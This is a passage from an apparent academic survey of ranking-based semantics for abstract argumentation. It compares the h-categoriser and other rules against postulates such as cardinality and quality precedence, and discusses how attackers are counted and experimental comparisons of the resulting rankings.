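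The example by Amgoud and colleagues, in which three minor criteria together match a major one, does not establish a value for α. In their graph, each minor criterion is the subject of an attacker with one reply, and the major criterion is the subject of an unattacked attacker, which would give α = 1.585. But a criterion is minor because people care less about it, whether or not anyone has replied to the objection. A weighted graph can record importance directly. If the three minor objections have weight 1/3 each, the major one has weight 1 and none has a reply, the weighted h-categoriser balances them at α = 1.

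The house-buying example by Doder and colleagues has a similar difficulty. One house has a single drawback, which is that it is very expensive. The other has three drawbacks with two replies each. For example, it is far from the school, but there is a metro station in front and another school nearby. The h-categoriser ties the houses because three attackers of strength 1/3 add up to 1, the strength of the objection to the first house's price. Whether this is right depends on how much the metro station and the other school help and how expensive the first house is. If the price were only slightly too high, most buyers would probably not consider the houses equal.

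One can calculate α for the example of the red car and the blue car. By a rough estimate, each of the two objections to the blue car still has an expected cost of 900 euros after its reply. If the red car costs 1,000 euros more, 1,000/900, or about 1.11, such objections would match the price difference, and setting 2^α = 1.11 gives α of about 0.15. If it costs 4,000 euros more, about 4.44 objections would match the difference, and α is about 2.15. The h-categoriser's tie at α = 1 is correct only if the difference is 1,800 euros. An unweighted graph omits the sizes of the objections, so α has to substitute for them, and a single value can be right only on average over many debates.

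With weights, the h-categoriser reproduces both verdicts that Amgoud and Ben-Naim found intuitive. If a weight of 1 stands for 4,000 euros, the objections about engine trouble and theft each have a weight of 0.25 before any reply. If each reply has a weight of 1/9, it reduces the strength of the objection it attacks by 10%, to 0.225. The objections to the blue car then have a total strength of 0.45. The price objection to the red car has a weight of 0.25 when the difference is 1,000 euros, so the red car ranks higher. At 4,000 euros the weight is 1, and the blue car ranks higher.

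This supports using weights more than it supports α = 1, since any α from 1 to about 6.5 gives the same two verdicts with these weights. However, the price difference at which the order changes depends on α. It is about 1,270 euros at α = 2, and only α = 1 puts it at 1,800 euros, where the expected costs are equal. So α = 1 is well justified when the weights measure something that adds up, such as money, but much less so when they are degrees of trust or numbers of votes, because two half-trusted objections need not do as much harm as one fully trusted objection.

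Without such a scale, a designer could ask people to judge a few simple cases and choose the α that fits best. The designer might also find that no α fits. Suppose people think that three attackers with one reply each are together as strong as one unattacked attacker, so that α is 1.585. Under the formula, it then takes about 4.4 attackers with two replies each, or about 14 with ten replies each, to match one unattacked attacker. Someone who thinks that a second good reply disposes of an objection almost completely would want a number far larger than 4.4, but changing α to get it would also change the other numbers.

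For a particular debate, it may be more useful to report where the order changes than to choose an α. In the first three of the four graphs with which Amgoud and colleagues introduce their semantics, the two arguments they compare have the same order at every α. In one of these, the first argument has two attackers with one reply each, and the second has an attacker with two replies and an attacker with three. The second ranks higher because it has the same number of attackers and they are weaker. The order depends on α only in the fourth graph, where one argument has three weakened attackers and the other has one attacker at full strength. A program could report that this order changes at α = 1.585, and users would then only have to decide whether three weakened objections outweigh one at full strength.

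## What each postulate implies and excludes

A designer who cannot choose directly between cardinality precedence (CP) and quality precedence (QP) could compare which other postulates each one implies and which it conflicts with. In 2016 Bonzon and colleagues checked seven semantics against 18 postulates, and in 2023 Bonzon and colleagues extended this to 13 semantics and 20 postulates. In between, Besnard and colleagues studied how the postulates relate to each other.

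### Counter-transitivity

Amgoud and Ben-Naim wrote two postulates that compare groups of arguments, for cases in which the number and the strength of attackers support the same ranking. A group S is at least as strong as a group T if one can pair every member of T with a different member of S that ranks at least as high. S is strictly stronger if it also has more members than T or if at least one of its members outranks its partner.

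- **Counter-transitivity (CT).** If Att(b) is at least as strong as Att(a), then a ⪰ b.
- **Strict counter-transitivity (SCT).** If Att(b) is strictly stronger than Att(a), then a ≻ b.

The pairing exists only if b has at least as many attackers as a, and b's strongest attacker ranks at least as high as a's. So neither CT nor SCT applies when one argument has more attackers and the other has the strongest one. In the seven-argument test graph, h attacks c, g attacks d, c and d attack a, and e attacks b. The arguments c and d cannot be paired with different attackers of b, because b has only one attacker. The argument e cannot be paired with c or d either, because both rank lower than e in any ranking that satisfies CP or QP. CT and SCT therefore do not determine the order of a and b.

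SCT is compatible with either CP or QP alone, at least on graphs without cycles. The burden-based semantics (Bbs) satisfies CP and SCT. On graphs without cycles, the strongest-first rule, which compares attackers from the strongest down, satisfies QP and SCT. Max-based semantics satisfies QP but not SCT, since extra attackers of equal strength make no difference.

SCT implies void precedence (VP), which requires unattacked arguments to rank strictly above attacked ones, because an unattacked argument has no attackers to pair and the other argument has more attackers. Bonzon and colleagues reported in 2016 that SCT also implies CT, but they corrected this in 2023. If the attackers of a and b tie one for one, CT requires a and b to tie, while SCT requires nothing. SCT implies CT only together with a postulate that forces this tie.

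### Attack versus full defence

An attack branch of an argument is a path of attacks that leads to it from an unattacked argument in an odd number of steps. A defence branch is the same kind of path with an even number of steps. In the test graph, a has two defence branches, from h and from g, and b has one attack branch, from e.

**Attack versus full defence (AvsFD)** applies to graphs without cycles. If a has no attack branch and b's only attacker is unattacked, then a ≻ b, no matter how many defence branches a has.

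The table gives the results that Bonzon and colleagues reported in 2023, with one qualification for fuzzy labelling. Four kinds of semantics in it need a short explanation.

- Counting semantics adds up defenders and subtracts attackers at every distance, with less weight for distant ones.
- Propagation semantics sends weights along the attack paths, and the variant in the table looks first at the weights that come from unattacked arguments.
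- Valuation with tuples, by Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, compares the numbers of attack and defence branches.
- Matt and Toni compute an argument's strength from a game between a proponent and an opponent, each of whom picks a set of arguments.

| Semantics | CP | QP | VP | SCT | AvsFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion-based, burden-based | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| h-categoriser, α-burden, counting | no | no | yes | yes | no |
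| Propagation (one variant) | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Tuples, Matt and Toni's game | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Fuzzy labelling | no | only between attacked arguments | no | no | yes |
| Graded acceptability | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Grounded, two levels | no | no | no | no | yes |

In 2016 Bonzon and colleagues described AvsFD as a kind of boundary between semantics in which an objection does no decisive harm once someone has answered it and those in which even an answered objection always counts against its target, as SCT requires. The boundary is not strict, because the propagation variant satisfies both AvsFD and SCT, and so does the strongest-first rule on graphs without cycles. A semantics can let every answered objection do some harm while ensuring that no number of them does as much harm as one unanswered objection.

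QP implies AvsFD, because QP ranks every argument that the grounded semantics accepts above every argument it rejects. In an acyclic graph, the grounded semantics accepts any argument with no attack branch and rejects any argument whose only attacker is unattacked.

CP excludes AvsFD because the two postulates rank a and b in opposite orders in the test graph. CP ranks b above a, although Dung's grounded semantics accepts a and rejects b. CP even ranks a below c and d, the two attackers that h and g defeat.

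This conflict remains even if "at least as acceptable" replaces strict preference. Bonzon and colleagues weakened the postulates in this way to see which ones the grounded semantics would satisfy. It satisfies the weakened forms of ten postulates, including VP and QP, but not CP, because weakened CP still requires b to rank at least as high as a.

Whether this counts against CP depends on whether a reply cancels an objection or only weakens it. If a reply only weakens an objection, enough answered objections may outweigh one unanswered objection, as they do under the h-categoriser, and there is no reason to accept AvsFD. AvsFD is therefore not a neutral test of CP and QP, because it requires the same ranking as QP in the central case.

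### Adding an objection together with its reply

CP also excludes the postulate "addition of a defence branch" (+DB), which requires an attacked argument to become more acceptable when it gains a new defence branch. Bonzon and colleagues express this as a ranking within one graph by comparing the argument with an unchanged copy of itself.

Suppose u attacks v and u′ attacks v′, so that v and v′ are in the same position. Then add an argument r that attacks v′ and an argument s that attacks r. Now v′ has two attackers and v has one, so CP requires v to rank above v′. But +DB requires v′ to rank above v, because the path from s to r to v′ is a defence branch.

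The conflict extends beyond CP, since Bonzon and colleagues prove that no semantics can satisfy +DB, SCT and the requirement that arguments with identical ancestries tie. In the example, u and u′ tie, and v′ has r as an extra attacker, so SCT also ranks v above v′. The h-categoriser violates +DB for this reason.

QP also conflicts with +DB, although the 2023 list of nine incompatible pairs omits this one. The proof needs a longer defence branch, which the definition of +DB allows. Let x attack y and y attack a, and let x′, y′ and a′ be a copy. Then add a chain in which s₄ attacks s₃, s₃ attacks s₂, s₂ attacks s₁ and s₁ attacks a′.

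1. By VP, the unattacked x ranks above s₂, which has an attacker.
2. The only attacker of y is x, and the only attacker of s₁ is s₂. So QP ranks s₁ above y.
3. The only attacker of a is y, and s₁ attacks a′. So QP ranks a above a′.
4. The chain is a defence branch for a′, which already had an attacker. So +DB ranks a′ above a.

A stronger version of +DB, which also covers unattacked arguments, contradicts VP and therefore both CP and QP, since each implies VP. If an unattacked argument gains an attacker that is itself attacked, it must rank below its unchanged copy under VP but above it under the stronger version.

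+DB is not obviously desirable. In the example with u and v, v′ still faces the unanswered objection u′. Adding another objection and a refutation of it gives no new reason to believe v′, unless a reply counts as positive support. Valuation with tuples treats replies as support, because it counts defence branches in an argument's favour.

CP conflicts far more often with a principle about defenders given by Besnard and colleagues. Under this principle, if every defender of b is also a defender of a, then a ranks at least as high as b. Whenever a has all the attackers of b and at least one more, a also has all the defenders of b, so the principle ranks a at least as high as b, while CP ranks b strictly higher. This is their example of strong incompatibility. However, VP and QP also exclude the principle, because it depends only on defenders and so would tie an unattacked argument with one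 whose only attacker is unattacked, as neither has a defender.

### Arguments that attack themselves

Self-contradiction (SC) requires an argument that attacks itself to rank strictly below every argument that does not. It is appealing because a self-attacking argument is flawed even if no other argument attacks it.

Besnard and colleagues use three arguments to show that CP conflicts with SC. Argument a attacks itself and b, and c attacks b. CP ranks a above b because a has one attacker and b has two, while SC ranks b above a because a attacks itself.

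The 2023 list again does not mention QP, but a three-argument graph shows that QP also conflicts with SC. Let a attack itself, and let e attack b. VP ranks e above a because e is unattacked. Since a is its own only attacker, e outranks every attacker of a. QP therefore ranks a above b, while SC ranks b above a.

Dung's semantics does not support SC in either graph. In both, an unattacked argument attacks b, so the grounded semantics rejects b but leaves a undecided. A defender of SC has to hold that self-contradiction is worse than an unanswered objection.

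Of the thirteen semantics in the 2023 comparison, only Matt and Toni's game satisfies SC. The game's proponent must pick a set that contains the argument being evaluated and gets a reward of 0 if the set contains an internal attack, so a self-attacking argument always results in 0. The other semantics treat a self-attack like any other attack, so an argument attacked only by itself can rank above an argument with several attackers.

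QP therefore conflicts with two of the three postulates that conflict with CP here, and implies the third, AvsFD. The published list makes QP look compatible with more postulates than it is, because CP appears in five of the nine pairs and QP in one.

### The objection from persuasion

Cardinality precedence (CP) and quality precedence (QP) both imply void precedence (VP), so an objection to VP is also an objection to CP and QP. In 2016, Bonzon and colleagues called VP necessary for a good ranking, but they made an exception for persuasion in *A parametrized ranking-based semantics compatible with persuasion principles* (2021).

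The example is a sales pitch for a diesel car. The seller describes it as a high-performance family car priced at 32,000, then raises two objections and answers them. The first is that diesel engines generally perform worse than petrol engines, to which he replies that the difference is negligible with the new engines. The second is that the price seems high, to which he replies that diesel engines last longer, so the cost pays off over time. This is procatalepsis, the rhetorical device of raising an objection in order to answer it before the audience can raise it.

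The pitch's graph has the same shape as a's half of the test graph, with two objections, each with one reply. If the pitch is more convincing than the bare claim, an argument with two answered objections should rank at least as high as an unattacked one. VP forbids this ranking for any number of answered objections.

The semantics that the 2021 paper introduces can rank an argument with answered objections above an unattacked one. Each unattacked argument sends out a weight of 1, which is multiplied by a factor δ between 0 and 1 at every step. The weight counts in favour of arguments an even number of steps away and against arguments an odd number of steps away. An unattacked argument therefore has a value of 1, and an argument with k objections, each answered by one unattacked reply, has a value of kδ². At δ = 0.8, two answered objections give a value of 1.28, so the argument ranks above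 an unattacked one. At δ = 0.4, the argument needs seven answered objections to rank higher. When two values tie, a second comparison takes all arguments into account.

This semantics satisfies neither CP nor QP at any δ. In the test graph, a has value 2δ² and b has value −δ, so a ranks above b, which violates CP. For QP, suppose b has three answered objections and one unanswered one, while a has a single answered objection. At δ = 0.8, b's value is 1.12 and a's is 0.64, so b ranks above a. This violates QP because b's unanswered objection outranks a's only objection. At smaller values of δ, b needs more answered objections to produce the violation.

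The objection to VP depends on leaving the customer's own objections out of the graph. A customer who hears only the bare claim may well think of the price and the engine unprompted. If the graph includes these two objections without replies, the comparison is between a claim whose two objections are answered and the same claim with both unanswered. Most of the semantics in the table then rank the pitch higher without violating VP. Under the h-categoriser, for example, the claim scores 1/2 with the replies and 1/3 without them.

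Bonzon and colleagues argue, however, that an unattacked argument should rank highest if all the information is available, but that the graph of an unfinished debate may lack objections that people have not yet raised. An argument in such a graph may have no attackers because nobody has read it. Void precedence (VP) then ranks it above every argument that has survived criticism, and cardinality precedence (CP) similarly favours arguments that have attracted little criticism. This is a good reason not to use either postulate on young debates, but it does not apply when the graph is complete.

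Persuasion also involves fading, in which arguments lose influence with distance. The 2021 paper cites a study by Tan and colleagues of debates on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, in which arguments more than ten steps away had no effect. CP fits well with such a cut-off because it depends only on direct attackers. QP does not fit, because it can force a strict order based on a difference a hundred steps away. For instance, it ranks the last argument in a chain of 101 above the last argument in a chain of 103.

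### Graded acceptability and rankings based on extensions

Grossi and Modgil refine Dung's notion of defence in *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation*. Their example is a suspect whom the law presumes innocent. The case for guilt rests on opportunity and motive. An alibi answers the point about opportunity, and another argument answers the one about motive. They hold that the presumption of innocence is better defended with both answers than with one, although Dung's semantics accepts it either way.

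Graded acceptability replaces Dung's single test with a family of tests that have two parameters, m and n. An argument passes relative to a set X if fewer than m of its attackers have fewer than n attackers in X. One starts with X empty and repeatedly replaces it with the set of arguments that pass, until X stops changing. With m = n = 1, the result is the grounded extension. A larger m allows more attackers to go without enough replies, and a larger n raises the number of replies each attacker needs. Argument a ranks at least as high as b if a is in the final set for every m and n for which b is.

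| Test on the seven-argument graph | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| m = 1, n = 1 | passes | fails |
| m = 2, n = 1 | passes | passes |
| m = 2, n = 2 | fails | passes |

Each argument passes a test that the other fails, so a and b are incomparable. This violates both CP and QP, which require a strict preference. Adding replies to a's attackers does not make them comparable, because even if each attacker has 100 replies, a still fails the test with m = 2 and n = 101, which b passes. Graded acceptability therefore favors neither number nor strength, but it gives no ranking in the cases where a designer would need one.

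Bonzon and colleagues describe several other proposals that keep the statuses that Dung's semantics assign and use a ranking only to separate arguments with the same status. All of them must place a above b in the test graph, because a is accepted and b is rejected, so none can satisfy CP. Whether they satisfy QP depends on the ranking that breaks the ties. They do with max-based semantics, because it never reverses the order given by the grounded semantics, so the combination is identical to max-based semantics alone.

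With the h-categoriser, they do not. Suppose p has one attacker, which is unattacked, and q has two attackers. Each of q's attackers has one attacker, which is itself attacked by an unattacked argument. The grounded semantics rejects both p and q. The h-categoriser gives p a score of 1/2 and q a score of 1/(1 + 2/3 + 2/3), or about 0.43, so the combination ranks p higher. But p's attacker outranks both of q's attackers, so QP requires q to rank higher.

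*Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* orders sets of arguments by how close they come to being acceptable. CP and QP compare single arguments, so they apply only after a ranking of arguments is derived from that order. A derived ranking that uses only membership in Dung's extensions violates both postulates. A graph without cycles has just one extension, so the ranking would tie all of its members, while VP requires arguments without attackers to rank above those with attackers. A derivation that also uses the order among the other sets could avoid these ties, but it would still violate CP if it ranked accepted arguments above rejected ones.

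### Choosing a semantics by its postulates

Bonzon and colleagues call postulates such as CP, QP and SCT local, because they depend only on an argument's direct attackers or defenders. They think such postulates encode choices that are justified in some situations but seem "hardly general". They find postulates about changes to a graph, such as +DB, more appealing. In 2023 they added that the application should determine which postulates matter.

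This seems right for CP and QP. In the example of the red car and the blue car, the better choice depends on the price difference, so no fixed precedence always gives the correct order. But the problem doesn't come from being local. SCT is just as local and much easier to accept, because it applies only where number and strength agree. And +DB, which is not local, relies on the questionable idea that an answered objection is better than no objection.

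Counting the postulates that each semantics satisfies would not answer the designer's question either. Bbs and the propagation variant that satisfies both SCT and AvsFD tie for the highest total in the 2023 table, with 15 out of 20. On the test graph, however, Bbs ranks b above a, while the propagation variant ranks a above b.

The totals also count some properties more than once. A semantics that satisfies CP automatically satisfies VP and the postulate that an added attack branch lowers an argument's rank, and one that satisfies CT automatically satisfies two postulates about ties. A violation on a single unusual graph counts as much as a violation on most graphs, and a family with a parameter counts as satisfying a postulate only if it does so for every value of the parameter. Bonzon and colleagues point out that two semantics can satisfy the same postulates and still rank arguments differently,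 as the h-categoriser and the α-burden semantics often do.

Besnard and colleagues suggest instead that a user select a few principles and that software warn about conflicts and redundancies, then derive the ranking. They try this with CP and SCT on the five-argument graph in which u attacks v and w, w attacks z, v attacks z, z attacks y, and y attacks v. CP puts u first, then w and y, then v and z. SCT orders the remaining pairs, giving u ≻ y ≻ w ≻ z ≻ v, the same ranking as the discussion-based semantics. For two arguments that attack each other, however, CP and SCT together entail no comparison.

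Replacing CP with QP also gives a complete ranking of the five arguments, u ≻ z ≻ y ≻ w ≻ v, and moves z from fourth place to second. QP determines everything except the order of w and v, which SCT adds because v has the attacker y in addition to u. The grounded semantics accepts u and z and rejects the other three, so the ranking from CP places an accepted argument, z, below two rejected ones.

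## What counts as one attacker

Cardinality precedence (CP) compares arguments by their number of attackers. Attackers are easy to count in an abstract graph, where each node is one argument. But whoever built the graph had to decide whether a remark contained one argument or three, and under CP the ranking depends on that decision.

### One objection, several attackers

In structured argumentation, a program builds the graph from a set of premises called a knowledge base. An argument consists of some of these premises, called its support, and a conclusion that follows from them. It attacks another argument if its conclusion contradicts one of the other's premises.

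Suppose an argument relies on the premise p, that a car is reliable. The knowledge base also contains t, that the car did badly in a magazine's test, and t → ¬p, that if it did badly, it is not reliable. Together, t and t → ¬p imply ¬p, which is one objection to p. This objection can turn into several attackers in three ways.

- Restating it: the same premises also support ¬p ∧ ¬p and infinitely many other formulas equivalent to ¬p.
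- Padding it: if the knowledge base also says that the car is red, then t, t → ¬p and the colour together support ¬p as well. With k idle premises, the objection has 2ᵏ versions.
- Splitting it: someone replaces t → ¬p with two lines of reasoning. A bad test result means a weak engine, and a car with a weak engine is not reliable. A bad test result also means poor brakes, and a car with poor brakes is not reliable. Now two different supports lead to ¬p, although both rely on the same test.

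*Argumentation-based Ranking Logics* (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2015) excludes the first two by keeping one representative of each group of equivalent conclusions and allowing no superfluous premises in a support. These rules don't exclude splitting, because neither of the two supports contains the other.

After this filtering, the number of attackers has a logical meaning. A minimal conflict is an inconsistent set of premises that becomes consistent if one removes any member. For classical logic, Amgoud and Ben-Naim prove that an argument's number of attackers equals the number of minimal conflicts containing each of its premises, summed over the premises. Their example has the premises p, ¬p, q and p → ¬q. Its minimal conflicts are {p, ¬p} and {p, q, p → ¬q}, so p belongs to two conflicts, while ¬p and q belong to one each. The burden-based semantics (Bbs), which satisfies CP, ranks ¬p above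 p and q above ¬q, whereas Dung's semantics support only tautologies in this example.

This is a good case for counting attackers, but the count depends on how the premises are written. The argument from p and q to p ∧ q has three attackers, because the second conflict counts once for p and again for q. If the knowledge base contains the single premise p ∧ q instead of p and q, the argument for p ∧ q has only two.

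### The effect of a duplicate

Suppose argument a has one attacker, which is itself attacked by nine unattacked arguments, and argument b has one unattacked attacker. Someone then repeats a's attacker, and the same nine arguments attack every copy. Argument b scores 0.5 under both the h-categoriser and max-based semantics.

| Copies of the objection to a | CP | h-categoriser score of a | Max-based score of a |
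|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no verdict | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 2 | b higher | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 10 | b higher | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 20 | b higher | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Under CP, one repetition is enough to put a below b. Under the h-categoriser, a tie requires ten copies because each has a strength of only 0.1. Under max-based semantics, repetition has no effect.

The h-categoriser loses this advantage when the objection has no replies. A second copy then lowers the target's score from 1/2 to 1/3, as a second independent objection would. Under the card-based semantics, which satisfies CP, the second copy lowers the score from 1/3 to 1/4.

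Even under max-based semantics, a repeated objection can weaken a. If nobody repeats the nine replies after the second posting, the new copy has full strength and a falls from 0.67 to 0.5. A program that derives attacks from premises avoids this, because two arguments with the same support have the same attackers. On a debate platform where users draw the attacks, a participant could restore an answered objection to full strength by rewording it.

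### Results for logical argumentation

Heyninck, Raddaoui and Straßer (2023), in *Ranking-based Argumentation Semantics Applied to Logical Argumentation*, allow arguments with unnecessary or even inconsistent assumptions. In their main setting, an argument is any set of assumptions, which are premises one may give up. A set attacks another if, together with any indisputable premises, it entails the negation of one of the other's members. The assumptions p, ¬p and q give eight arguments. The argument {p} has four attackers, {¬p}, {¬p, q}, {p, ¬p} and {p, ¬p, q}, although the only contradiction is between p and ¬p. Each further unrelated assumption doubles the number of attackers.

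Void precedence (VP) puts unattacked arguments above attacked ones. In this setting, it only places the empty set above all other sets. An inconsistent set entails everything in classical logic, so {p, ¬p} attacks even {q}, and every non-empty set has an attacker. Heyninck and colleagues therefore propose logical void precedence, under which a set whose members belong to no minimal conflict ranks at least as high as every non-empty set. They prove that this postulate follows from monotony, the condition that a ranks at least as high as b if every attacker of a also attacks b.

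Their h-categoriser scores for the example are 0.71 for {q}, 0.52 for {p} and {¬p}, and 0.41 for {p, ¬p, q}. These scores fit a graph without {p, ¬p}, {p, q} and {¬p, q}. With all eight sets, the scores are 0.62, 0.41 and 0.31. The ranking stays the same in this example, but the scores depend on how many redundant sets the graph includes.

The main theorem connects rankings with culpability measures, which quantify how much each premise is to blame for an inconsistency. It applies to any semantics that satisfies monotony and VP and gives unattacked arguments the same score in every graph. If the premises are consistent with one another, they all get this top score. Any premise in a minimal conflict gets a lower score. A premise also ranks at least as high as any consistent premise that entails it. Monotony also ensures that a self-contradictory premise never ranks above another. Some existing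 measures lack this property. For the premises p ∧ ¬p, q, ¬q ∧ r and ¬q ∧ s, one assigns blame of 1/3 to the self-contradictory premise and 2/3 to q.

Heyninck and colleagues also list the h-categoriser among the semantics that satisfy CP. They don't define CP but cite the 2016 comparison by Bonzon and colleagues, which uses the usual definition. The h-categoriser's tie in the seven-argument test graph shows that the claim is false under that definition. They also say that CP implies monotony, but CP does not apply to two arguments with the same attackers, whereas monotony requires them to tie. Despite both mistakes, the theorem still applies to the h-categoriser, which satisfies counter-transitivity and therefore monotony.

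They prove the same four properties for arguments with separate supports and conclusions, under five definitions of attack, if the semantics satisfies counter-transitivity. This robustness doesn't extend to the whole ranking. For example, the seven assumptions p, ¬p, s, r, r → ¬s, u and u → ¬s give one objection to p and two independent objections to s.

| How the program builds arguments | Attackers of p | Attackers of s | Ranking under CP |
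|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, minimal supports | 1 | 2 | p higher |
| All sets of assumptions | 78 | 74 | s higher |

The order changes because the objection to p needs only one premise, ¬p, and half of the 128 sets contain it. Each objection to s needs two premises, and only a quarter of the sets contain both. Counting all sets therefore gives more weight to objections with fewer premises, a factor unrelated to the number of objections.

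### Counting derivations from rules

Assumption-based argumentation derives conclusions with explicit rules. Each assumption has a contrary, a sentence that counts against it. *Ranking-based Semantics for Assumption-based Argumentation* (Skiba, Thimm and Wallner, 2023) builds one argument for each derivation, ranks these arguments with an existing semantics, and uses that ranking to order the assumptions.

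Each derivation of an assumption's contrary counts as a separate attacker, so splitting an attack into several derivations still increases the number of attackers. Suppose the car's reliability and the soundness of the magazine's test are both assumptions. A rule that leads directly from the test to "unreliable" gives one attacker, while two derivations, one through the engine and one through the brakes, give two. The reliability assumption then has a burden of 3 instead of 2 under Bbs, although both derivations use only the assumption about the test. Counting minimal sets of assumptions instead of derivations would give one attacker in both cases.

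Two theorems by Skiba and colleagues assume that the underlying ranking is total and satisfies CP. The first is that adding a rule for deriving an assumption's contrary never improves that assumption's position. The second is that turning a framework into a graph and back preserves the order of its assumptions. Both proofs rely on the inference that an argument with no more attackers than another ranks at least as high. But CP doesn't determine the order of two arguments with equally many attackers, so the theorems need a further condition on ties.

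### Accrual of reasons

Another approach, called accrual, is to merge all arguments for the same claim into one. There is a long debate about whether reasons accrue. The philosopher John Pollock denied that they do so automatically. A second witness usually strengthens a case, but not if the two witnesses tend to agree only when they have invented a story. In his view, anyone who relies on the combination has to argue for it separately.

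Bart Verheij defended accrual with legal examples. A mitigating circumstance may outweigh either of two offences alone, but the two together may still justify punishment. Henry Prakken accepted accrual with restrictions. Combined reasons may be weaker than each one alone. For example, heat and rain are each a reason not to go jogging, but rain on a hot day may be pleasant. Once reasons are combined, they should no longer count separately, and a flawed reason should not be included.

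Merging attackers that share a conclusion can reverse the ranking under CP. Suppose a has ten attackers that all conclude ¬p, and b has two attackers that contradict different premises. CP ranks b higher before merging. After merging, a has one attacker and b still has two, so CP ranks a higher.

Amgoud and colleagues (2016) distinguish compensation from accrual. Accrual combines arguments for the same claim into one argument, while compensation concerns how the attacks on an argument add up when one evaluates it. In the example of the red car and the blue car, the objections about engine trouble and theft make different claims, so accrual would leave them separate. One must still decide whether the two together outweigh the price objection.

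### Discounting overlapping attackers

Merging two arguments is too crude when they overlap only in part. *Gradual Semantics Accounting for Similarity between Arguments* (Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues) takes an example from an online debate about human mortality. One participant argues that nobody has ever lived to 150, so we should not expect to without dramatic medical discoveries. Another argues that everyone in history has died and far fewer people are alive now than have died, so immortality looks less and less possible. A third replies that a possibility approaching zero is still not zero. This reply attacks the second argument but not clearly the first, and merging the two would make it count as an attack on both.

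They propose to discount the shared part instead. Their aim is normative. Repetition may persuade people, but a platform may want a ranking that resists users who repeat an argument under false identities. An attacker's novelty is the part it does not share with the other attackers. Comparing attackers in pairs is not enough to measure this. For example, suppose three attackers have three premises each, and every pair shares exactly one premise. They use seven different premises in all if the same premise appears in all three attackers, but six if each pair shares a different one.

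Amgoud and David (2021), in *A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity*, first reduce the attackers' strengths for similarity, then combine them and apply the result to the target. In their example, the target has three unattacked attackers, all recommending lower taxes. The first appeals to better living standards, the second to quality of life, which they treat as the same reason, and the third to healthcare and social justice, which partly overlaps with the first. If the degree of overlap is α, one possible adjustment gives the attackers strengths of 1, 0 and 1 − α. Under the h-categoriser's formula, the target then scores 1/(3 − α) instead of 1/4. At α = 0.5 this is 0.4, more than the 1/3 of an argument with two independent attackers. CP ranks the target below that argument because the target has three attackers rather than two.

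CP also contradicts a principle that Amgoud and colleagues call redundancy freeness. This principle requires an attacker to have no effect if it adds nothing new to other attackers that are at least as strong, whereas CP requires it to lower its target's rank. A defender of CP can propose removing duplicates before counting. This works for exact copies, but the three partly overlapping attackers above amount to 1.5 attackers, so CP would have to compare amounts of new content instead of whole numbers.

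Max-based semantics satisfies redundancy freeness without measuring similarity, but it also ignores independent objections. If two laboratories find different faults in a car, the second finding, if no stronger than the first, has no more effect than a repetition of it. A defender of quality precedence (QP) could count the second finding by using the strongest-first rule, but that rule counts duplicates as well, so it also needs a measure of similarity to distinguish a new finding from a second report of the first.

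Two objections that share an attacker in the graph may rest on the same evidence. A refutation of the magazine's test, for example, attacks both the engine objection and the brake objection, while independent objections usually need separate refutations. Bbs and the discussion-based semantics don't use this clue. It is also unreliable, since two objections can share evidence that nobody has yet challenged.

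When similar attackers have different weights, a semantics also needs a rule for combining those weights. Suppose two nearly identical attackers have weights of 1 and 0.15. If the weights represent the credibility of sources, it makes sense to use the more credible version and ignore the other. If they represent votes, Amgoud and colleagues suggest that averaging may be more appropriate. With averaging, an unpopular copy weakens the original objection, so adding an attacker can help its target, which only one of their three methods rules out.

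## Computer experiments on how much the choice matters

Two rules that rank some pair of arguments in opposite orders may still agree on almost every other pair. In 2023 Bonzon and colleagues ran 14 published rules, counting different parameter settings separately, on 19,460 computer-generated argument graphs to measure how often the rules disagree. Excluding one rule, no two rules' rankings differed by more than 8.44% on average. This is lower than one might expect from the dispute over cardinality precedence (CP) and quality precedence (QP), partly because of how the study measures disagreement.

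### Rankings on 19,460 generated graphs

Ten thousand of these graphs imitate online debates. Each has a central argument, called the issue, with 6 to 15 attackers, and each attacker is the root of a tree with at most six further arguments. These graphs have no cycles and contain 32.5 arguments on average.

The other 9,460 graphs have 10 to 100 arguments and come from three standard models of random networks. The Erdős–Rényi model includes each possible attack with a fixed probability, here between 0.15 and 0.95. The Barabási–Albert model gives a small number of arguments many links and most arguments only a few. The Watts–Strogatz model produces tight clusters with short paths between them.

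Bonzon and colleagues compared rankings with a version of Kendall's tau. For each pair of arguments, two rankings get 0 points if they agree, 1 if they give opposite strict orders, and 0.5 if only one of them ties the pair. The score is the total divided by the number of pairs, written as a percentage, so identical rankings score 0% and exactly reversed ones score 100%. The table shows averages over all the graphs.

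| | Dbs | Bbs | h-categoriser | Fuzzy labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion-based (Dbs) | 0 | 0.77 | 2.00 | 25.43 |
| Burden-based (Bbs) | 0.77 | 0 | 1.88 | 25.37 |
| α-burden, α = 0.3 | 2.49 | 2.48 | 1.56 | 25.33 |
| α-burden, α = 1 | 2.00 | 1.88 | 0 | 25.09 |
| α-burden, α = 10 | 2.40 | 2.13 | 2.21 | 24.55 |
| Counting semantics | 0.97 | 1.44 | 1.55 | 25.35 |

The semantics do not group by whether they satisfy CP. Dbs and Bbs, the two that satisfy it, give nearly the same rankings, but Dbs is even closer to one of the propagation semantics, at 0.67%, and almost as close to the counting semantics, neither of which satisfies CP. A small α doesn't bring the α-burden semantics closer to Dbs and Bbs either, since it is further from both at α = 0.3 than at α = 1.

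Fuzzy labelling is the outlier, differing from every other rule by at least 24%. Bonzon and colleagues say this is because it ignores the number of attackers. Ties probably explain much of the distance, because fuzzy labelling has only three levels here. A ranking that tied all arguments would be 50% away from any strict ranking without reversing any pair, so ties alone could produce a distance of 25%. The experiment left out Max-based semantics, which satisfies QP and has many levels, so it did not compare a finely graded QP rule with a CP rule.

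### What a small average can hide

Some of the agreement is automatic, because every rule tested except fuzzy labelling puts unattacked arguments at the top, tied with each other. If half of the 32 arguments in a debate have no attackers, about three quarters of the pairs include at least one unattacked argument, and all these rules must agree on those pairs.

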